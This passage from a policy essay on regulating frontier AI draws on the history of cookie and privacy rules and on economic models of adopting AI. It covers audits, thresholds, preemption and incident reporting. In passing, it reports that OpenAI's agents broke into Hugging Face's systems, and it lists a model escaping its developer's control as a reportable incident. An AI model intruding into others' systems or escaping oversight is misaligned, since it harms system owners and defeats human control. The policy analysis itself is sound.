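| 100 | 20 | 34 | 42 | 25% |
| 100 | 40 | 48 | 42 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 34 | 312 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 48 | 312 | 5.6% |

When the possible harm is ten times larger, acting now is much better than waiting, whichever cost of repeal applies. This is why people who fear a catastrophe are willing to act on thin evidence. But someone could also justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough harm, so an estimate of H needs support from tests or past incidents.

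For ordinary harms, the result depends heavily on R, how hard a rule is to repeal. In 1996 a browser that refused third-party cookies could have accepted them again after a software update, so R was small. A law that has created work for auditors, lawyers and licensed verifiers would be harder to repeal.

In the model, legislators correct their mistakes once they know the truth. If they instead never repealed an unneeded rule, and it cost society 100 in lost benefits over the following years, acting now would cost 10 + 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 90, much more than waiting. If they did repeal unneeded rules, but the industry had an even chance of blocking a late rule, and the harm then continued at a further cost of 300, waiting would cost 0.3 × (100 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 300) = 81, much more than acting. Dickinson and Frazier fear the first outcome, and Callander fears the second. A version of each happened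 in online advertising, where Europe kept its consent banners and most browsers kept Netscape's default for decades.

The model also assumes that an early rule prevents all the harm, but the IETF's standard did not. Its strongest assumption is that everyone learns the truth even while the practice is restricted, although the experiments with consent banners, for example, depended on websites already using them.

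### Learning from tests or from use

Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI mainly because they assume different things about this kind of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it only when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how soon it would come, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the new technology, and how much harm that would do.

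People learn about the technology's risk as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's illustration, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would reduce that 20% to about 8%. Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up later.

In the model, a more productive technology can justify slower adoption. If the new technology raises annual output growth from 2% to 2.6%, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector, compared with almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. This is partly because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes future output more valuable relative to today's, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses for sectors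 where the possible damage is small compared with the benefits.

Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them, and a government could help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved relatively safe elsewhere. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and the figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

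Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and are more likely to discover it the more they use it, so they learn nothing by waiting. He calls the alternative, in which people learn about harm without any adoption, "lab learning".

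An invented example shows why it matters whether people can stop using AI once they discover damage. Suppose that AI brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and that there is a 40% chance it also does damage of 30 in each. Using it for the first period loses 2 on average (10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2). If people can stop after discovering damage, they also have a 60% chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining another 10, so trying it is worth 4 on average (−2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4). If they can't stop, there is also a 40% chance of losing another 20 in the second period, and the average falls to −4 (4 − 0.4 × 20 = −4).

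| How people learn | Can they stop? | Adopt fully now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| From use | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| From use | No | −4 | 0 |
| From perfect laboratory tests | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| From perfect laboratory tests | No | −4 | 6 |

In this example, full adoption now beats waiting only when people learn from use and can stop afterwards. If laboratory tests can settle the question, waiting for them is better even if adoption is reversible. Gans's general results are less clear-cut because he also considers partial adoption. When adoption is irreversible, people who would otherwise have adopted AI fully should hold back a little to see what happens. People who would otherwise have rejected it may have reason to try it on a small scale.

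Limited trials can combine some of the advantages of both kinds of learning. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage policy. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a restricted trial, and after a trial either allows the system's release or withdraws it. In the paper's model, this works better than a tax because the regulator can't observe how dangerous developers believe their systems to be.

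For frontier AI, the right assumption depends on the danger. The AI Security Institute's tests were imperfect, but they provided useful knowledge of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a network before any harm occurred, without letting anyone attack a real company. A successful attack could be very hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution makes most sense under these conditions. For dangers of this kind, governments should require testing now and hold back a model when tests show a serious danger that its safeguards do not control.

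The effects of ads in AI assistants are closer to Gans's case. Gans notes that a social media algorithm can seem harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. A government will learn more about chat advertising by letting companies try it and requiring them to share data on the results. That is a reason to permit such ads, but not to let the companies choose the default, because researchers can study ads among people who have opted in.

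Learning from use also works only if a government can still act on what it learns. Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible, but Callander argues that it becomes harder to reverse as the industry gains political power. Netscape could have turned off third-party cookies in 1996 by changing a setting. Google announced in 2020 that it would remove them from Chrome, then abandoned the plan five years later.

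## What early rules for frontier AI should contain

The advertising cases are better evidence about what early rules for frontier AI should say than about when to adopt them, because they show which rules companies got around and which they had to obey.

### Duties on the companies that set defaults

Most privacy law relies on individuals to protect themselves. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, trace this approach to the fair information practices, which the US government first drew up for its own records. Those principles assumed that people knew who held their data and could ask to correct it. That assumption failed with web tracking, because people had no dealings with the ad servers that assigned ID numbers to their browsers. It fails again when AI developers copy text about people from all over the web to train their models. King and Meinhardt conclude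 that asking individuals to manage their data across hundreds or thousands of relationships "fundamentally does not scale".

King and Meinhardt regard Europe's cookie banner as a failed experiment and Apple's tracking prompt as one of the best alternatives so far. They cite an estimate that 70% of people refused tracking when shown Apple's prompt, somewhat more than AppsFlyer's early figures implied. They propose that every account start on its most private setting and that regulators decide what companies may ask for, such as permission to train a model on a customer's data. Under such a rule, a company could not use someone's past chats with an AI assistant to choose ads until that person agreed.

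Consent can't address catastrophic risks, because someone who uses an AI model can't agree, on a hospital's behalf, to the risk that another user will attack the hospital's computers. Bommasani and colleagues similarly contrast AI with seat belts, since nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. The state frontier laws therefore rightly put their duties on developers.

Giving a few companies this responsibility can also give them power over their competitors. Apple's prompt burdened other companies' apps more than Apple's own. A law can limit this problem by setting the terms itself and applying them equally to these companies' products and their competitors'.

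### Legal force for technical standards

Companies could easily ignore AI standards that lack legal force, as they ignored Do Not Track, which didn't have the legal backing that Global Privacy Control has. The June draft of a federal AI law would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards" for security, according to Roll Call. A developer in a hurry could skip a voluntary test, as Netscape ignored the cookie standard.

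In comments on a draft of the California report, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that developers may become less willing to keep voluntary promises as their models improve, because delaying a more valuable model costs more. It gave the example of Google, which it said had broken a 2023 promise to publish a report on every significant new model.

A law that names a particular standard may keep that standard in use for too long. If Congress had made P3P compulsory in 2001, browsers might still have to support it. A safer law would set a duty, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and let an agency decide which methods are good enough. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. It sets the duties, and a separate code of practice explains how to meet them.

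### Rules that produce evidence

Developers know much more about their models than governments do, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that make developers share what they know. They cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. The index measures what companies publish, not how safe their models are.

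Companies can disclose more without protecting anyone. In its surveys, the FTC gave websites credit for posting privacy policies, whether or not they kept their promises. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns of similar "transparency-washing" in AI. If a developer says only that a model's risk is "medium", outsiders can't tell whether its tests were any good. The group wants developers to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests. It also suggests regular reports, because many small updates can add up to a very different model even if none seems to need its own report.

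The US Constitution's protection of free speech limits what a law can force companies to publish. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule is not too burdensome. A rule requiring companies to publish test results would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to publish an opinion about whether a model is acceptable.

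Employees may know what a company has left out of its reports. But whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and releasing a model without the tests promised in a safety plan may not be illegal. SB 53 narrows this gap in California by penalising large developers that don't follow their published plans. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider also protecting people who report, in good faith, risks that don't involve illegal acts. Covering contractors as well as employees would bring in more information, but would cost companies more.

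Much of the best evidence on online tracking came from outsiders, including the researchers who found the false P3P labels and those who tested whether websites complied when users refused cookies. They didn't need permission, because anyone can visit a website. People who test an AI model often need an account with its developer, and Bommasani and colleagues report that many developers' terms of service forbid independent safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for such work, known as a "safe harbor". Attackers might pose as researchers to gain this protection, so the law would need rules about what testers may do and when they must tell the developer about a flaw.

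A safe harbor helps mainly after a model is on sale. The Center for Democracy & Technology also wanted California to encourage developers to give qualified outsiders access to a model before release, when a bad test result could still change the decision about whether to release it.

### Checks that companies do not control

TRUSTe handled complaints about the advertising networks that paid it and gradually stopped publishing what it found. King and Meinhardt see a similar danger in privacy impact assessments, in which a company studies the risks of its own product. They write that businesses end up "grading their own homework" without a common standard.

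*Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) found the same weakness in a draft of the EU's AI Act, which let AI companies define their own standards for reducing risk. The paper suggested that lawmakers may have allowed this because they feared regulators lacked the technical knowledge to set the standards.

The most useful lesson from the GDPR and the draft AI Act is that lawmakers can make enforcement easier by including some duties that are simple to check. To prove a breach of the GDPR, a regulator only has to show that a company trained a model on personal data without a valid legal ground, but it was unclear what would prove under the draft AI Act that a developer had done too little about risk. A duty to run specific tests and send the regulator the results is much easier to enforce than a duty to "take appropriate measures".

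Wolff and colleagues also pointed out that many of the largest GDPR fines were for data breaches, which the previous law already covered. They feared that regulators would keep enforcing familiar rules and that the AI Act would become mostly symbolic. That may be less likely now, since the study of fines they relied on ended in May 2020 and the final Act lets the AI Office evaluate models itself. But the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models is too new to tell whether they were wrong.

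American states disagree about outside audits. California's SB 53 omits the audits that earlier proposals included, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but Illinois requires them. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. Sending the full results only to the government would address most of that concern.

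Auditors are harder to keep independent when the developers they check choose and pay them, as H.R. 9925 would allow. A regulator could instead assign an auditor to each developer and collect the fee itself. But few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so the regulator might at first have hardly anyone to assign.

### Thresholds a regulator can change

If only legislators can change a threshold, as with COPPA's age limit, an AI law may soon cover the wrong models. Bommasani and colleagues describe four ways to decide which models a law should cover:

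| What the law measures | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Small companies can build powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training computation | It is a poor guide to danger |
| The model's abilities | Score on a hacking test | Nobody knows the score until after training |
| The model's reach | Number of users | Nobody knows the number until after release |

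Developers can estimate training computation before they start training, which gives them time to prepare. But more efficient methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend using training computation only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look.

They also want regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number. The AI Act lets the Commission consider other evidence, such as how many businesses use a model, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold. H.R. 9925 is much less flexible because officials could only raise its thresholds.

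Companies should not be the only ones who decide whether a rule covers them. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, warn that a rule may have little effect if companies alone make that decision.

An adjustable threshold can also weaken a law, as probably happened when California raised one in its privacy law. A regulator should have to publish its evidence before raising or lowering a threshold.

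### Money, reviews and expiry dates

An AI law needs a budget for enforcement from the start. The FTC had brought no case over false P3P labels by 2010, and European regulators imposed only small fines over website cookies until the end of 2020. The June draft authorised three years of funding for the federal center and let it collect licence fees from verifiers and pay technical experts more than the usual government salary. Congress would still have had to approve the money each year. Licence fees are steadier, but they could make the center reluctant to close down the verifiers that fund it.

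Europe's consent rule has no expiry date, so the banner stays whenever governments fail to agree on a replacement. With an expiry date, deadlock would end the rule instead. Companies that dislike a safety duty that expires after three years only have to block its renewal in Congress. But if the preemption of state laws expires after three years, deadlock gives the states their power back, so companies that want a single national rule have to bargain for it.

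The June draft would have ended both preemption and the federal center's powers after three years. If Congress had then done nothing, the states could have made new rules, but the federal system of licensed verifiers would have lost the body that ran it. Renewal can fail even when a law is useful to companies. A 2015 law lets them share information about cyber threats without breaking competition rules, but Roll Call reported in June that a long-term renewal was stuck, partly because politicians objected to the federal cybersecurity agency.

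It therefore makes sense to keep safety duties in force until lawmakers replace them, to make reviews of those duties compulsory, and to put expiry dates on preemption. Reviews do give opponents regular chances to weaken a rule. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would revise the AI Act before all of it had taken effect. In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser connect this decision to pressure from the Trump administration and say that civil society groups feared losing protections they had fought for. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser still defend revision as a normal part of regulating something that keeps changing. A review is probably harder to misuse if the law requires it to start from published evidence, such as a record of incidents.

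### Preemption as a floor or a ceiling

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stronger protections, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The planned SAFE AI Act would set a floor, while H.R. 9925 would set a ceiling on the subjects it covers.

Bommasani and colleagues give tobacco as an example of weak federal rules overriding stronger efforts by the states. In 1966 federal regulators began to require a single line on cigarette packs, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this in place of something stronger, and they also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. By contrast, Congress passed no general online privacy law that could override the states, so California was free to make a preference signal legally binding.

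The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California restricted how developers train models, people in Texas would get a model shaped by a law they had no vote on. The argument is weaker for duties to provide information, such as disclosure and incident reporting, because writing a second report is much cheaper than training a second model. Yet these are the duties that H.R. 9925 would preempt.

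Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, sensibly argues that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". A federal floor easily meets that test, and a ceiling could meet it if the federal duties were strong and preemption began only once they were in force. H.R. 9925, however, would preempt state laws before its verifiers were ready.

### What to fix early and what to leave adjustable

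Some parts of a law become harder to pass as an industry grows, because companies have more to lose from them. Regulators can write other parts better as they learn more. The advertising cases support putting the first kind in the statute and letting an agency adjust the second.

| Fix in the statute | Leave adjustable | Case behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of company must act | The threshold for coverage | Europe put the duty to ask on websites and has been unable to move it to browsers |
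| The duty to test models and report incidents | Test methods, types of incident and deadlines | The FTC could update COPPA's list but not its age limit |
| The regulator's right to inspect, and outsiders' right to test | Report forms and rules on redaction | TRUSTe published less and less about complaints |
| A protective default for personal data | The wording of requests and the exceptions | Netscape's default lasted for decades in most browsers |

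The cases are little help in deciding when a government should block a model's release, because no rule on cookies had to prevent a sudden disaster.

### One duty written in two ways

Suppose a legislature wants to know about serious incidents involving AI models. It might write this:

> Before a person uses a large language model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the developer must inform them of any serious incident involving the model and obtain their consent to continue.

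This would probably turn out like the cookie rule, even though it sounds strict. Every AI assistant would open with a notice, and most people would click "Continue" without reading it. Developers would decide for themselves what counted as serious. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the rule would have required OpenAI to give notice to the model's users but not to Hugging Face.

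The legislature could instead write:

Early rules for frontier AI should require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of them. A developer should have to report any event in which its model contributed to a death or serious injury, entered a computer system without the owner's permission, or escaped the developer's control. The regulator should decide by rule which developers are covered. It should be able to add types of incident to this list and later remove those it added, but not the original three. It should also be able to inspect developers' records, and be required to accept reports from employees, researchers and users. Each year it should publish the number of incidents of each type and state, with reasons, whether it will change its rules.

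A few words make most of the difference:

| First version | Second version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "inform that person" | "report to the Agency" | Somebody with the power to act receives the information |
| "serious incident" | "entered a computer system without the owner's permission" | A regulator can prove that a developer failed to report |
| "large language model trained with more than 10^26 operations" | "decide by rule which developers are covered" | The rule can cover new kinds of model |
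| "consent to continue" | "state with reasons whether it will change its rules" | The agency has to use what it learns |

The second version follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to start with a short list of harms and expand it as reports come in, because a very broad definition can bury important reports under trivial ones. They also recommend combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. The agency can't remove the three original types of event, so a later government would have to change the law to weaken the core of the reporting duty.

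Developers could object that an agency with this much freedom might keep adding to their work. They might also fail to report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is compulsory, as it is for bad reactions to vaccines. Confidentiality can help. In aviation, pilots and others report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which runs the system for the regulator. A similar arrangement might work for near misses in AI, but the public would still need to know about serious harm.

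California's SB 53 is already fairly close to the second version. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass the reports on to lawmakers, other state agencies or the federal government. The office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Its first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the requirement has no end date, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the legislature still has to pass any update to the law's definitions that a state agency recommends.
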